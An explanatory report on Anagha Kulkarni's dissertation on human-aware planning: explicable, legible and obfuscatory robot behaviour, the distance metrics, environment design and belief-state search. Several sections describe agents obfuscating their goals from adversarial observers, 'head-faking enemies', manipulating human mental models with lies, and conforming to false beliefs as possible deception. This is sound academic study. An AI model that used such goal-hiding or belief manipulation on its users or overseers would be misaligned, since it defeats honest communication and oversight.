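# Anagha Kulkarni's dissertation on interpretable and obfuscatory behavior in human-aware AI systems

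## What the dissertation argues and how its parts fit together

*Synthesis of Interpretable and Obfuscatory Behaviors in Human-Aware AI Systems* is Anagha Kulkarni's 2021 doctoral dissertation in computer science at Arizona State University. It is about automated planning, the branch of AI in which a program works out a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. Kulkarni studies the case in which a person watches a robot, forms expectations about it and guesses what it is trying to do. The person can guess wrong because they misunderstand the robot or see only part of what it does. Kulkarni argues that the robot should reason about the watcher's beliefs while it plans. It can then make its behavior easy for a teammate to understand or hard for an adversary to interpret, and she claims that "a single underlying algorithmic framework" can produce both kinds of behavior.

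Researchers call a system human-aware if it uses a model of the human's beliefs and perception to choose its actions. Kulkarni's research poster, which shares the dissertation's title, gives the example of a smart car that is not human-aware because it requires its driver to take the wheel suddenly, without allowing for the driver's response time.

Subbarao Kambhampati, who directs the Yochan research group at Arizona State, advised the dissertation. The committee consisted of Ece Kamar of Microsoft Research, David E. Smith, retired from NASA Ames Research Center, and Siddharth Srivastava and Yu Zhang of Arizona State. In 2022 the International Conference on Automated Planning and Scheduling (ICAPS) gave it an honorable mention for its Best Dissertation Award, according to the ICAPS list of past awards. That year's conference page calls it the "runner-up" (ICAPS, 2022). The award citation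 repeats the claim of a single framework almost word for word from Kulkarni's abstract, so it is more an endorsement than an independent check. This account is based on that abstract, the poster and the papers the dissertation draws on, not on the dissertation's full text.

### Planning in front of an observer

A classical planning problem consists of a starting state, a goal and a model of the available actions. For each action, the model lists the conditions that must hold before the agent can take it, the changes it makes and its cost. The planner knows the starting state, and each action has exactly the effects listed in the model.

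Suppose a robot is next to a parcel in a storeroom and has to take it to an office. The robot can pick up the parcel (cost 1), go through a doorway (cost 1), go around by a corridor (cost 4) and put the parcel down (cost 1). The doorway is too narrow for a loaded robot, so "go through the doorway" has the precondition "the robot is carrying nothing". The best plan is therefore "pick up, corridor, put down", at a cost of 6, rather than "pick up, doorway, put down", which would have a cost of 3. This description of actions, preconditions, effects and costs is the agent's model, written M_R.

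Suppose a colleague in the office doesn't know about the narrow doorway. The colleague's mental model of the robot, M_H, lacks that one precondition, so the colleague expects the robot to arrive through the doorway. When it heads for the corridor instead, the colleague thinks it has malfunctioned, although the plan is optimal under M_R.

A second gap comes from the limits of what the colleague can observe. Suppose the storeroom holds two parcels for different offices. The colleague cannot see into the room but can hear the robot's arm, which makes the same noise whichever parcel it lifts. Even a colleague whose M_H is perfect cannot tell which parcel is on its way. The sensor model describes this limit. *Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2019), a survey of research on interpretable behavior, defines the model as a function Ω: a × s → o, which assigns an observation o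 to each pair of an action a and the resulting state s. When several pairs yield the same observation, the observer cannot tell which of a set of states is the true one; this set is called the belief state.

Kulkarni's abstract counts the sensor model as part of the mental model. Separating the two is still useful, because the papers behind the dissertation mostly varied one and held the other fixed. Chakraborti and colleagues found the same division across the field. In most research on cooperative settings, the observer could see everything but had a mistaken M_H. In most research on adversarial settings, the observer's view was restricted and M_H was assumed to match M_R. None of the work on obfuscation in their survey considered an adversary who was also wrong about how the agent works.

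A reader could mistake one more model for M_H. Kambhampati's (2019) conference keynote, *Synthesizing Explainable Behavior for Human-AI Collaboration*, separates the human's picture of the agent from the human's own goals and capabilities. An agent that knows the human's goals and capabilities can help the person finish a task or stay out of the way when both need the same resource. An agent that knows the human's picture of it can anticipate how its actions will look. In practice, the agent has only an approximation of either, which it must assume, construct or learn.

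### Explicable, legible and predictable

Before the survey, authors had used "explicable", "legible", "predictable" and "transparent" with overlapping and sometimes conflicting meanings. Chakraborti and colleagues distinguish the first three using three small grids. In each grid, a robot moves from cell to cell and cannot go backward.

In one grid, the observer knows the goal and expects the robot to head straight for it. The robot has an arm that sticks out and might hit a wall, so a detour may be better under the robot's own model, M_R. Even if the detour is better, only the straight path is explicable, meaning close to what the observer expects.

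The legibility grid has three possible goals, and the observer does not know which is real. A path whose first move reveals the goal is legible, while one whose start fits all three leaves the observer unsure.

In the predictability example, the observer again knows the goal, but several equally short routes lead to it. After the first step on one route, there is only one way to finish, so the observer can foresee the rest. The other routes leave two ways open until after the second step. All of these routes are explicable, because the observer expects a shortest path, but only one is predictable from the first step. A route can also be predictable without being explicable. In the grid with the protruding arm, an observer who expects efficient behavior would not expect the detour, but once it has begun, there is only one way to complete it.

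A little notation shows why one framework might cover both cooperative and adversarial observers. Let G(o) be the set of candidate goals that the observer thinks some plan could reach while producing the observations o, and let P(o) be the set of plans that the observer thinks could reach a known goal while producing o. A legible plan makes G(o) small, and a predictable plan makes P(o) small. An agent makes G(o) large to hide its goal and P(o) large to hide its plan. Each pair uses the same set and differs only in the direction of the optimization. Explicability fits this pattern less well, because the agent checks whether its plan is among those the observer would have expected, or how far it is from them, and counting alternatives can't determine either. The symmetry therefore makes the claim of a single framework plausible for legible and obfuscatory behavior, but supports it much less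 for explicable behavior.

Kulkarni uses "legible" more broadly than the survey does. On her poster, legible behavior conveys information about the agent's goals or its plans, which makes predictability a kind of legibility.

These definitions depend on how well the observer reasons. An observer who assumes optimal behavior will rule out a goal as soon as the robot departs from every optimal plan for reaching it. A more cautious observer keeps every goal the robot could still reach, however roundabout the plan. Work on explicability and on legible motion usually assumes an observer who expects optimal behavior, or learns the observer's habits from human feedback, while Kulkarni's work on legible and obfuscatory plans assumes the cautious observer. A plan that leaves three goals possible for the cautious observer may therefore reveal the true goal to one who expects optimal behavior.

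Predictability applies only while the agent is acting, because it concerns the part of the plan still to come. Legibility is also mostly useful then, because the final state often reveals the goal anyway. But when the observer's sensors are poor, the final state may not reveal the goal, so legibility and obfuscation still matter over a whole plan in Kulkarni's setting. Chakraborti and colleagues also distinguish obfuscation, which leaves several goals plausible, from active deception, which may make a decoy goal look more likely than the real one.

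### The behaviors and the papers behind them

Most of the behaviors in the dissertation have a paper of their own. Explicable behavior has two, *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, which Yu Zhang presented with Kulkarni and others at the robotics conference ICRA in 2017, and *Explicability as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, which Kulkarni and co-authors presented at the multi-agent conference AAMAS in 2019. Legible and obfuscatory behavior share a paper, *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments*, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2019. In it, Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018) compute both plans that protect privacy from adversaries and plans that team members can easily follow.

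*Resource Bounded Secure Goal Obfuscation*, from a 2018 AAAI symposium, deals with an adversary who reruns the planner to test a guess. Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2020) address teammates and adversaries together in *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously*. The poster gives no reference for assistive behavior, but Kulkarni's publication list includes a matching 2021 workshop paper, *Planning for Proactive Assistance in Environments with Partial Observability*.

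| Behavior | What the agent tries to do | Observer | Main thing the agent models | Paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicable | Stay close to what the observer expects | Cooperative | M_H | Zhang and colleagues, ICRA 2017; Kulkarni and colleagues, AAMAS 2019 |
| Legible | Help the observer infer its goal or plan | Cooperative, with a partial view | Sensor model | Kulkarni and colleagues, AAAI 2019 |
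| Assistive | Reduce the human's work without adding cognitive load | Cooperative, with a partial view | Sensor model | Kulkarni and colleagues, ICAPS workshop 2021 |
| Obfuscatory | Keep the observer from inferring its goal or plan | Adversarial | Sensor model | Kulkarni and colleagues, AAAI 2019 |
| Securely obfuscatory | Hide its goal even if the adversary reruns the planner | Adversarial | Sensor model and the adversary's use of the planner | Kulkarni and colleagues, AAAI symposium 2018 |
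| Mixed | Be legible to teammates and obfuscatory to adversaries | Both at once | What each audience can observe | Kulkarni and colleagues, AAMAS 2020 |

Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2022) point out in *Obfuscatory Behavior and Deceptive Communication* that an adversary may infer the robot's internal information from what it observes and use it to interfere with the robot's objectives. A secure variety of obfuscation is needed because leaking little information is not enough if the adversary can work out the secret from the method used to hide it.

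### Three ways to close the gap

The parcel robot example shows the research program behind the table of behaviors more clearly than the table does. The robot's best plan does not match what its colleague expects, and Kulkarni's work offers three kinds of remedy.

The robot can conform by looking for a plan that achieves its goal and resembles what M_H predicts, even if that plan is not optimal. Kambhampati describes this as a trade-off between optimality in M_R and distance from the expected plan. Much depends on the quality of M_H. A designer can often assume that people expect short paths when a robot is simply moving through space, but people's expectations vary widely for tasks with many steps, so Kulkarni and her co-authors had to learn or construct M_H from human feedback. Chakraborti and colleagues question how well a model learned from a crowd will suit any one person.

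The robot can also choose actions partly for how they change the observer's beliefs, since every observation the observer receives rules some possibilities in or out. It picks actions that rule out false goals when the observer is a teammate, and actions that keep false goals possible when the observer is an adversary. Kulkarni and her co-authors call this controlled observability planning.

Neither remedy gets a loaded robot through a narrow doorway. When explicable behavior is impossible or inefficient and the robot repeats the task often, a designer can change the environment in advance. If someone locks the doorway, for example, the robot's colleague will also expect it to take the corridor. *Designing Environments Conducive to Interpretable Robot Behavior* (2020) develops this idea. A year earlier, Chakraborti and colleagues had warned that changing a building removes options permanently,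 whereas a robot that chooses an explicable plan can choose differently next time. They had also criticized the whole field for studying one-off encounters, and suspected that people would need explicable behavior less as they got used to a robot's quirks. The 2020 paper partly addresses this criticism by studying repeated tasks.

The obvious way to clear up the colleague's confusion is for the robot to explain its plan. Others in Kambhampati's group treat explanation as model reconciliation, in which the agent looks for a small set of corrections to M_H that would make its plan look reasonable. The parcel robot needs only one correction, "I cannot carry a parcel through that doorway", and does not have to describe all of M_R.

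### Between Chakraborti's dissertation and the 2022 book

Kulkarni's dissertation builds on the 2018 dissertation of Tathagata Chakraborti, another student of Kambhampati's. Earlier human-aware planners typically used only a model of the human's own task. Chakraborti added the human's mental model of the agent, so that the agent could explain a plan or, where explanation was unwelcome, choose an explicable one. Kulkarni keeps the mental model and the idea of explicable plans, but she gives far more room to the observer's limited perception and adds observers who are not on the agent's side. Kambhampati's Yochan Lab taught interpretable and obfuscatory behavior together in *Synthesizing Explainable and Deceptive Behavior for Human-AI Interaction* (2020), a conference tutorial by Kambhampati, Chakraborti, Sarath Sreedharan and Kulkarni. The tutorial covered obfuscation under the heading "Manipulating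 Human Mental Model", along with deception and white lies.

Sreedharan's dissertation, *Foundations of Human-Aware Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making Problems* (2022), takes the work on explanation further. It covers users who have less information than the system, cannot follow its reasoning, or do not share a vocabulary with it.

In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, published by Morgan and Claypool in 2022, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) bring the two lines of work together. They describe how an agent with a model of the human's beliefs can either conform to the human's expectations or change them by explanation. They credit Chakraborti as "the driving force behind multiple topics and frameworks" in the book. Several chapters cover Kulkarni's subjects. One deals with explicable behavior and environment design, and another with legible behavior and controlled observability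 planning. After four chapters on explanation and on the balance between communication and behavior, obfuscation, secure obfuscation and mixed observers share a single chapter with lies. They have a smaller place than in the dissertation because the book is mainly about cooperation. The preface recommends mental models for teamwork but warns that an agent able to manipulate these models could lie to people. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati want such systems designed with "an overarching goal of beneficence to us".

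## Explicable behavior, which matches what the observer expects

The parcel robot's colleague expects it to come through the doorway. A planner for explicable behavior tries to stay close to that expectation while keeping an eye on what the trip costs the robot. Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, a longer version of their AAMAS paper, define an explicable plan as the plan π that reaches the goal and minimizes

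c(π) + δ*(π, π_H)

Here c(π) is the plan's cost under M_R, π_H is the plan the observer expects under M_H, and δ* measures how different π and π_H look to the observer. The observer already knows the starting state and the goal, so only the choice of actions can surprise them.

The plan that M_H predicts often doesn't work when the robot tries to carry it out. The loaded parcel robot, for example, would get stuck in the doorway. Other expected plans may be possible but far too inefficient. Kulkarni and her co-authors therefore treat M_H as "a guide, and not an oracle". The robot builds its plans from M_R and uses M_H only to judge how they will look to the observer.

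### Learning what people find odd

An earlier method, described in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (2015), did not use M_H. Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues, whose paper appeared at ICRA in 2017, considered the human's model of the robot "inherently hidden", so they learned how people label a robot's actions instead. Drawing on psychology, they assumed that people make sense of a plan by assigning each action to some task. In one example, a rover has to collect, store and observe things. It sets off toward a site it must observe, and an observer can label that move "observe". It then turns back for no apparent reason. The observer has no label for this second move, so it counts as inexplicable. A plan's explicability is the share of its actions that receive a label.

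Zhang and colleagues trained a conditional random field, a statistical model that labels each step of a sequence by taking the other steps into account, and used its predictions to steer a planner. They tested the planner on a robot that built towers from light and heavy blocks. The blocks looked identical, so a plan that avoided lifting a heavy one could seem pointlessly long. Thirteen people labeled videos of the robot solving eight problems. Explicability averaged 0.98 for the steered planner and 0.78 for a planner that minimized cost, and overall ratings of comprehensibility averaged 9.65 and 6.92 out of 10.

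Zhang and colleagues chose test problems in which the optimal plan was likely to look odd, so the gap is larger than one would expect on ordinary tasks. The training data were also less varied than their size suggests, because about 15,000 samples came from just 23 problems, multiplied by renaming the blocks. In a separate simulation, they chose a rover's plans by how well an observer could predict its next task. Explicability also rose, and the average plan grew from about 23.1 to 24.6 steps.

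They also suggested reversing the method, minimizing the same measures to confuse an enemy. This supports Kulkarni's later claim of a single framework only partly, because the observer in this setting knows the goal from the start. An inexplicable plan may therefore confuse an enemy without hiding anything about where the robot is going.

### Distance from the expected plan

Kulkarni and her co-authors assume that M_H is available as a planning model of the same form as M_R. They argue that factories and households often have clear norms for how to do a task, and that a designer can write these norms down. The expected plans are then the optimal plans under M_H, and a program can compare the robot's plan with the nearest of them. The comparison uses three distance measures from earlier planning research, each ranging from 0 to 1.

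*Action distance* compares the sets of actions in the two plans. It is 1 minus the ratio of shared actions to distinct actions across both plans. The parcel robot's colleague expects "pick up, doorway, put down" and sees "pick up, corridor, put down". The plans share two of four distinct actions, so the distance is 0.5.

*Causal-link distance* applies the same formula to causal links. A causal link joins an action to the next one through a fact that the first makes true and the second requires. For instance, taking the corridor puts the robot at the office, where it must be to put the parcel down.

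*State-sequence distance* compares the situations that the plans pass through, step by step. If the longer plan has n steps and the shorter has n′, the distance is

δ_S = (1/n) [ Σ d(s_k, s′_k) + (n − n′) ]

The sum runs over the first n′ steps, and d is 1 minus the share of facts the two states have in common. Each step missing from the shorter plan counts as a complete mismatch.

A lane change shows why one distance measure is not enough. In the simulated car that Kulkarni and her co-authors used, moving over one lane takes three "squeeze left" actions, and signaling takes one more. People expect the car to signal first. If it signals after the three squeezes, its action distance from the expected plan is still 0, because that measure ignores order, but the signal comes too late to warn anyone.

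State-sequence distance does reflect the difference between the two plans. If each state records only how far across the car is and whether its signal is on, the plans' states share no facts for three steps and match at the fourth, which gives a distance of 0.75. In the full car domain, the states contain more facts that both plans share, so the distance would be lower, but not zero.

To find out how much each distance matters to people, Kulkarni and her co-authors asked raters to mark every action in a plan as explicable (1) or not (0), and took the average as the plan's score. They then fitted a regression that predicts the score from the three distances. They call the fitted function the explicability distance, which is confusing because a higher value means a more explicable plan. Sreedharan and colleagues concede in their book that this measure is an approximation. Nobody knows which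 expected plan a person has in mind, so the method uses the nearest one instead.

### Reconciliation search

To find plans that the regression scores highly, Kulkarni and her co-authors modified an existing planner, Fast Downward, to run what they call reconciliation search. The search builds partial plans from the actions in M_R and compares each with a partial plan that reaches the same state under M_H. At every step it extends the partial plan with the highest predicted score and drops any extension that would exceed a cost limit. When it reaches the goal, it stores the plan and keeps searching.

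Reconciliation search keeps looking after it finds a first plan because a plan's score can rise or fall as the plan grows. Suppose a car turns left into a parking space, parks and only then switches on its left signal. The first two actions make sense but the third doesn't, so the score falls from two out of two to two out of three. A plan with a strange first action starts at zero but can still end at three out of four. A search that always follows the most promising partial plan may therefore reach the goal with the worse plan first. Reconciliation search continues until it has covered the possibilities within the cost limit, and anyone who stops it early can use the best plan found so far.

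The algorithm does not fully match the definition, which adds cost and distance. The search ranks partial plans by predicted score alone and uses cost only as an upper limit. If the designer sets that limit high, the robot could choose a plan with a much higher cost that is only slightly less surprising, so its behavior depends heavily on the limit.

### The car and the delivery robot

For the car study, Kulkarni and her co-authors recruited 20 licensed drivers. The drivers answered eight questions about how an autonomous car should behave, and a modeler turned the majority answers into M_H, leaving out two questions on which they were divided. The published account is inconsistent about one of the remaining questions. In the tally, 15 of the 20 drivers wanted the car to wait at a four-way stop until the intersection was clear, but according to the text, they preferred that it take its turn.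 The modeler followed the text, so if the tally is right, that part of M_H goes against what most of the drivers said.

The same drivers rated 40 plans for 16 driving problems. Four people rated nearly every plan, which produced 159 training samples. Of four regression methods, a random forest, which averages many decision trees, fitted best. Its R², the share of the variation in scores that the model accounts for, was 0.90, compared with 0.54 for a simple linear method.

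Kulkarni and her co-authors report the 0.90 as the value after training and describe no held-out plans, so it probably shows how well the forest fitted data it had already seen. The 159 samples are also not independent, because all the ratings of one plan share the same three distances, which leaves at most 40 distinct inputs. Even a random split of the samples would have put ratings of the same plan in both the training and test sets.

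The test on 13 new problems is better evidence. Ten raters gave the explicable plan a higher average score than the lowest-cost plan on every problem. The explicable plan had a higher cost on seven problems and the same cost on the other six, where the robot only had to choose the right plan among those with the lowest cost. Kulkarni and colleagues chart the costs for each problem but don't state an average increase.

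The second study used a Fetch robot, a wheeled machine with one arm, that delivered drinks, parcels and electronic devices on a tray. In the lowest-cost plan, the robot carried a drink and a device together. An expert wrote both models and gave that combination a higher cost in M_H because the drink might spill. Two people rated each training plan, which yielded only 40 samples. The random forest reached an R² of 0.75. Nine raters then judged plans for eight new problems and again preferred the explicable ones. All eight explicable plans had higher costs because the robot made separate trips.

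It is unclear what this second study measured, because the raters' expectation was arguably more accurate than the robot's own model, M_R. A drink next to a laptop is a real hazard that M_R did not penalize, so conforming to the raters' expectation corrected an omission. The method treats this case the same way as the lane-change example that motivates the paper, in which the passenger wrongly thinks sharp steering is reckless when it is safe for a car with superior sensors.

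The raters in both studies watched simulations or looked at pictures. Kulkarni and her co-authors showed that people found the explicable plans less odd, but did not measure workload or trust, which were their reasons for wanting such plans.

### Changing the room instead of the plan

Sometimes none of the robot's possible plans is explicable. Kulkarni, Sreedharan and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Environments Conducive to Interpretable Robot Behavior*, describe a restaurant robot that carries food from the kitchen to two booths. Customers expect it to pass between the tables, but it can't, so it always goes around them. If the owner puts up two barriers, customers can see that the direct route is closed and will expect the longer one.

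A good design has to keep three quantities low: the inexplicability of the robot's most explicable plan, the cost of the changes, and the cost of the plan itself. The third rules out designs that avoid surprising the observer by preventing the robot from doing its task, such as locking a food-delivery robot in a cage.

Repetition changes the balance. The owner pays for barriers once, whereas a robot that takes an expensive route to satisfy its audience pays on every trip. Customers also get used to odd behavior. Kulkarni and colleagues model this with a discount factor γ, under which each repetition of an odd plan counts for γ times as much as the one before. Over T repetitions the designer minimizes

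α · IE · (1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ) + β · C + κ · c · T

where IE is the inexplicability of one performance, C is the cost of the design, c is the robot's plan cost, and α, β and κ are weights. When the robot has several tasks, IE and c are averages over them. With γ at 0.9, ten odd performances count as about 6.5, and no number of them can count as more than 10.

In the restaurant, the designer could put barriers at any of six places. When the robot served a new customer only once, the program recommended no barriers, because their cost outweighed the surprise they would prevent. When it served the same customers up to ten times, the program recommended two barriers.

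Kulkarni and her co-authors then ran simulations in three domains from a planning competition, with 20 design problems in each. In Blocksworld, which involves stacking blocks, the simulated human wrongly believed that the robot could lift several blocks at once. In IPC-Grid, the human wrongly believed that the robot could move diagonally. In Driverlog, the mistaken belief was that packages could be loaded onto or unloaded from a truck wherever the driver was. The table gives average values without and with the chosen design.

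| Domain | Repetitions | Inexplicability | Plan cost | Change in total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 1 | 14.11 → 2.18 | 8.69 → 9.52 | −70% |
| Blocksworld | 10 | 91.90 → 14.20 | 8.69 → 9.52 | −66% |
| IPC-Grid | 1 | 3,571.84 → 1,455.39 | 24.84 → 24.84 | −59% |
| IPC-Grid | 10 | 23,264.19 → 9,479.32 | 24.84 → 24.84 | −59% |
| Driverlog | 1 | 2.26 → 1.60 | 8.46 → 9.17 | −6% |
| Driverlog | 10 | 14.70 → 8.93 | 8.45 → 9.71 | −7% |

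The paper reports that total cost falls by 94% for a single repetition in IPC-Grid. That figure seems to be a mistake, because it is calculated from the total for ten repetitions. The cost components given in the paper imply a fall of 59%.

The large percentages are also partly due to the scale. These experiments dropped the three plan distances and defined inexplicability as e raised to the difference in cost between the robot's plan and the expected one. Bringing a plan two steps closer to the expected length therefore divides the score by about 7.4, a fall of 86%, but nobody has shown that people feel 86% less surprised. A few problems with long detours can dominate the average, and they probably do in IPC-Grid, where the standard deviation is more than three times the mean. The measure also gives a perfect score to a plan that takes an unexpected route of the expected length, provided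 M_H allows it.

More repetition doesn't always favor redesign. In a Driverlog problem with 50 repetitions, the program chose no design at any of the four values of α that Kulkarni and her co-authors tried. The available designs made the driver get out of the truck before anyone loaded or unloaded it, which added steps to every run. These extra steps add up with each repetition, while the discounted surprise levels off. Barriers in a restaurant don't have this drawback, because they change what customers expect without changing the robot's route.

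The discount is an assumption, and no one measured how quickly observers lose interest. In the formula, observers stop minding the robot's odd behavior without ever learning the reason for it.

### Where M_H comes from

All the work after Zhang's labeling method depends on M_H, and in each case someone supplied it. Drivers filled in a questionnaire for the car, an expert wrote the model for the delivery robot, and the work on environment design takes M_H as an input. Relying on a supplied model is a serious limitation in settings without settled norms. Zhang's method doesn't need M_H to be supplied, but it does need a set of labeled plans for each new domain.

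Even an accurate M_H would not be enough to predict what people expect, because the planner also needs to know how people reason from it. Kulkarni and her co-authors assume that people expect the optimal plan under M_H. *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (2024) tested a related assumption in experiments where people guessed an AI's goal from its behavior. People guessed more accurately when the AI was designed on the assumption that they expected humanlike rather than optimal behavior. Their beliefs were also very noisy. The experiments concern what this report calls legibility, but they also raise doubt about whether people expect optimal plans in explicability.

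A language model could also stand in for the human observer. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, had GPT-4 judge whether a person would find a robot's plan explicable. It did well on 20 plainly described situations, but its answers became unreliable when they added details that should have made no difference. They used the September 2023 version of GPT-4, so the result may not hold for current models, but it suggests that any such stand-in should be tested with irrelevant details added.

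More recent work tries to do without a complete M_H. In *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026), a language model predicts where the robot and its user disagree, and the user can correct the robot if the robot is wrong. The researchers tried this on a wheelchair-mounted robot arm. The method needs no formal model of the user, but it only covers beliefs about the current state of the world, such as where a mug is. An explicable planner also needs to know what the user believes about the robot's abilities and costs.

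In *Investigating the Applications of Model Reasoning for Human-Aware AI Systems*, a dissertation that Sreedharan supervised, Caglar (2025) searches over the models themselves. One program monitors a person at work, estimates how likely they are to fail because of a false belief, and finds the smallest correction that would help. Many corrections can satisfy the same logical requirement, so Caglar also uses language models to pick the more plausible ones. This makes M_H easier to repair, but the search still has to start from some version of M_H. Caglar also assumes that the human and robot describe the task with the same facts and action names.

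### Conforming to a false belief

The other objection would remain even if M_H were perfect. An explicable plan fits what the observer already believes, and the observer may be wrong. Suppose the parcel robot can get through the doorway after all, but only by a slow and awkward maneuver. It goes that way because its colleague expects it to. The colleague now has more evidence that the doorway is easy, and may send the robot through it when speed matters.

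In the conclusion of the paper on plan distances, Kulkarni and her co-authors list "conforming to or reinforcing wrong human expectations" as a possible form of deception and leave it to future work. Their formula cannot distinguish this from helpful conformity because it includes the plan's cost and its distance from the expected plan, but has no term for how accurate the observer's beliefs are afterward.

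An explanation would correct the false belief, but it takes time and attention. Kulkarni and colleagues recommend explicable plans when the person is too busy for an explanation or the robot cannot give one. This is a reasonable argument for conforming to the person's expectations in an emergency. It is weaker for a robot that works beside the same person every day, because the misunderstanding has longer to do harm and the robot has more chances to correct it.

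Environment design does somewhat better. In the three simulated domains, implementing a design could mean telling people about a new rule or about moves the robot cannot make, which is close to explaining. The restaurant barriers explain less. Customers now predict the robot's route correctly, but they attribute it to the barriers and may still believe that the robot could pass between the tables without them.

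## Legible and obfuscatory behavior, which control what the observer infers

In controlled observability planning, the robot chooses actions based on the evidence they will give the observer. Kulkarni and colleagues use the example of a port, simplified here, where a management system has to load a crate onto a ship and also take in new cargo. An outsider knows that the port starts with one crate, and can tell when a crate is loaded or cargo arrives, but not which crate it is. If the system loads the ship first, the outsider knows what is on board. If the new cargo arrives first, the ship could be carrying any of several crates. Both plans have the same cost and leave the port in the same condition, so only the order of the actions determines whether the outsider can identify the crate on the ship.

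### How the observer's beliefs change

A controlled observability planning problem has four parts:

⟨D, 𝒢, Ω, O⟩

D is the planning domain, an ordinary planning problem without its goal. 𝒢 is the set of n candidate goals, including the true one. Ω here is the set of observations the observer can receive, and O: A × S → Ω is the many-to-one sensor model, where A is the set of actions and S is the set of resulting states.

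The observer knows everything in this description except which goal is the true one, so M_H matches M_R in all other respects. In a preprint of the paper, Kulkarni and colleagues conjecture that a mistaken model and a limited sensor can be translated into each other, which would bring explicable behavior under the same framework. In the published version, they say only that they intend to investigate the connection.

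When an observation o arrives, the observer replaces the belief state b with a new one:

b′ = { s′ : some action a leads from a state s in b to s′, and O(a, s′) = o }

The observer takes each state that was possible before, tries every action available there, and keeps the results that would have produced o.

The preprint gives a small example with four blocks that start in a single tower, with B on C, C on A, and A on D. The true goal is A on B, and the decoy goals are B on C and D on C. The observer can tell whether the robot is unstacking a block from another, putting one down on the table, picking one up from the table, or stacking one on another, but not which blocks are involved. An ordinary planner finds a six-action plan. The table shows how the beliefs of an observer who knows the starting arrangement change during the plan.

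| Robot's action | Observation | States the observer considers possible |
|---|---|---|
| Unstack B from C | unstack | 1, because only B is free to move |
| Put B down | put down | 1 |
| Unstack C from A | unstack | 1 |
| Put C down | put down | 1 |
| Unstack A from D | unstack | 1 |
| Stack A on B | stack | 3, with A on B, on C or on D |

Despite the poor sensor, the observer can follow every move but the last, because only one possible move could have produced each earlier observation. The last move leaves three possible states, all with B and D on the table. Only the true goal matches any of these states, so the ordinary plan reveals the goal to the observer.

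### Counting the goals and plans that remain

A plan that reaches the true goal is k-ambiguous if G(o), the set of candidate goals that fit the observations, has at least k members. It is j-legible if G(o) has at most j. The ordinary plan above is therefore 1-legible.

The 3-ambiguous plan in the preprint has 12 actions. After the same first six, the robot picks up C and puts it back, does the same with D, then picks up C again and stacks it on D. The last two actions hide the goal. The observer doesn't know which block the robot has picked up or where it has put it, so the three possible states become six and then 12. D is on C in one of the 12, and B is on C in another, so all three goals are now possible. Kulkarni and colleagues call the extra steps "time-wasting" actions. Lifting a block and putting it back leaves the observer with the same possibilities as before, so four of these steps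 don't help hide the goal and eight actions would have been enough.

In this example, the count is also a poor guide to what an observer would guess. A is on B in four of the 12 states, whereas each decoy holds in only one, so an observer who considered the states equally likely would still favor the true goal. The decoy "B on C" was also true at the start, so a robot with that goal would have had no reason to move, but the cautious observer assumed here still keeps it as a candidate.

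The preprint describes another plan as 3-ambiguous for an observer who can also see which block the robot is holding, but this plan does not meet the definition. The robot lifts C but never D, so D cannot be on C at the end, and only two goals remain possible.

When the observer already knows the goal, the robot can still hide or reveal how it gets there. An ℓ-diverse plan produces observations that fit at least ℓ plans for reaching the goal, with every pair at least a distance d apart. This distance can be calculated with any of the measures used for explicable plans. An m-similar plan produces observations that fit at least m plans, with no pair more than d apart, so the observer knows roughly, but perhaps not exactly, what the robot did.

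Sreedharan and colleagues illustrate plan legibility with a rescue robot that needs a medical kit, watched by someone who can only count its steps. The robot chooses a kit it can reach by two short paths over one it can reach by many longer paths.

The definition of an m-similar plan requires m to be at least 2, so, oddly, a plan that lets the observer identify every action does not qualify. In one passage, Sreedharan and colleagues say the aim is to leave at most m similar plans, but their formal definition requires at least m. One of the goal-based definitions sets a minimum and the other a maximum, whereas both plan-based definitions set a minimum number of plans and differ only in how far apart those plans must be.

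### One search with two replaceable parts

The dissertation claims a single framework because all four kinds of plan share the same search. Each node in the search contains the robot's actual state, s, and the observer's belief state, b. The search repeatedly extends the most promising node until it finds an acceptable plan. To switch between hiding and revealing, a designer replaces the goal test and the heuristic.

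The goal test decides whether a plan is acceptable. Goal obfuscation and goal legibility both require the true goal to hold in the state s. Goal obfuscation also requires k − 1 decoy goals to be possible in the observer's belief b, while goal legibility requires at least n − j of the other goals to be impossible in b.

The heuristic estimates how far a node is from an acceptable plan, and the search prefers low values. With "dist" for the estimated distance to a goal or set of goals, the two heuristics are:

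Obfuscation: h = dist(s, true goal) + dist(b, k − 1 decoys)

Legibility: h = dist(s, true goal) + dist(b, j − 1 permitted goals) − dist(b, n − j goals to rule out)

The formula adds a term that draws the search toward a goal and subtracts one that drives the observer's beliefs away from the goals to be ruled out. The claim that one algorithm can handle both friendly and adversarial observers rests mainly on this subtraction.

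In the preprint, the distance is the smallest number of steps after which all the facts in a goal might hold at once, according to a simplified forecast called a planning graph. When there are several decoys, the formula uses the distance to the farthest one. The published version uses a different estimate and aims the obfuscation search at a randomly chosen goal to protect against adversaries who know the algorithm.

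The legibility heuristic is not simply the reverse of the obfuscation heuristic, because its middle term draws the observer toward j − 1 false goals, although the definition merely permits them to remain. In the blocks example with j = 2, the robot stacks B on C before it stacks A on B. The resulting plan satisfies the definition, but it has eight actions and leaves two goals possible, whereas the ordinary plan has six and leaves one. This problem does not arise when j = 1, because the middle term disappears.

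Keeping track of beliefs makes the search take a lot of computation. A domain with |F| true-or-false facts has up to 2^|F| states and 2^(2^|F|) belief states, so five facts allow about 4.3 billion belief states. In its first round, the search therefore treats two nodes as duplicates if the robot's actual state is the same in both, even if the observer's beliefs differ. At the port, both orders of loading lead to the same actual state, so this round could discard the order that the system needs. Later rounds also compare a growing number of states from the observer's belief. Kulkarni and colleagues prove that the search will find a plan if one exists, but only if it can run all the rounds.

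### Legibility is the harder problem

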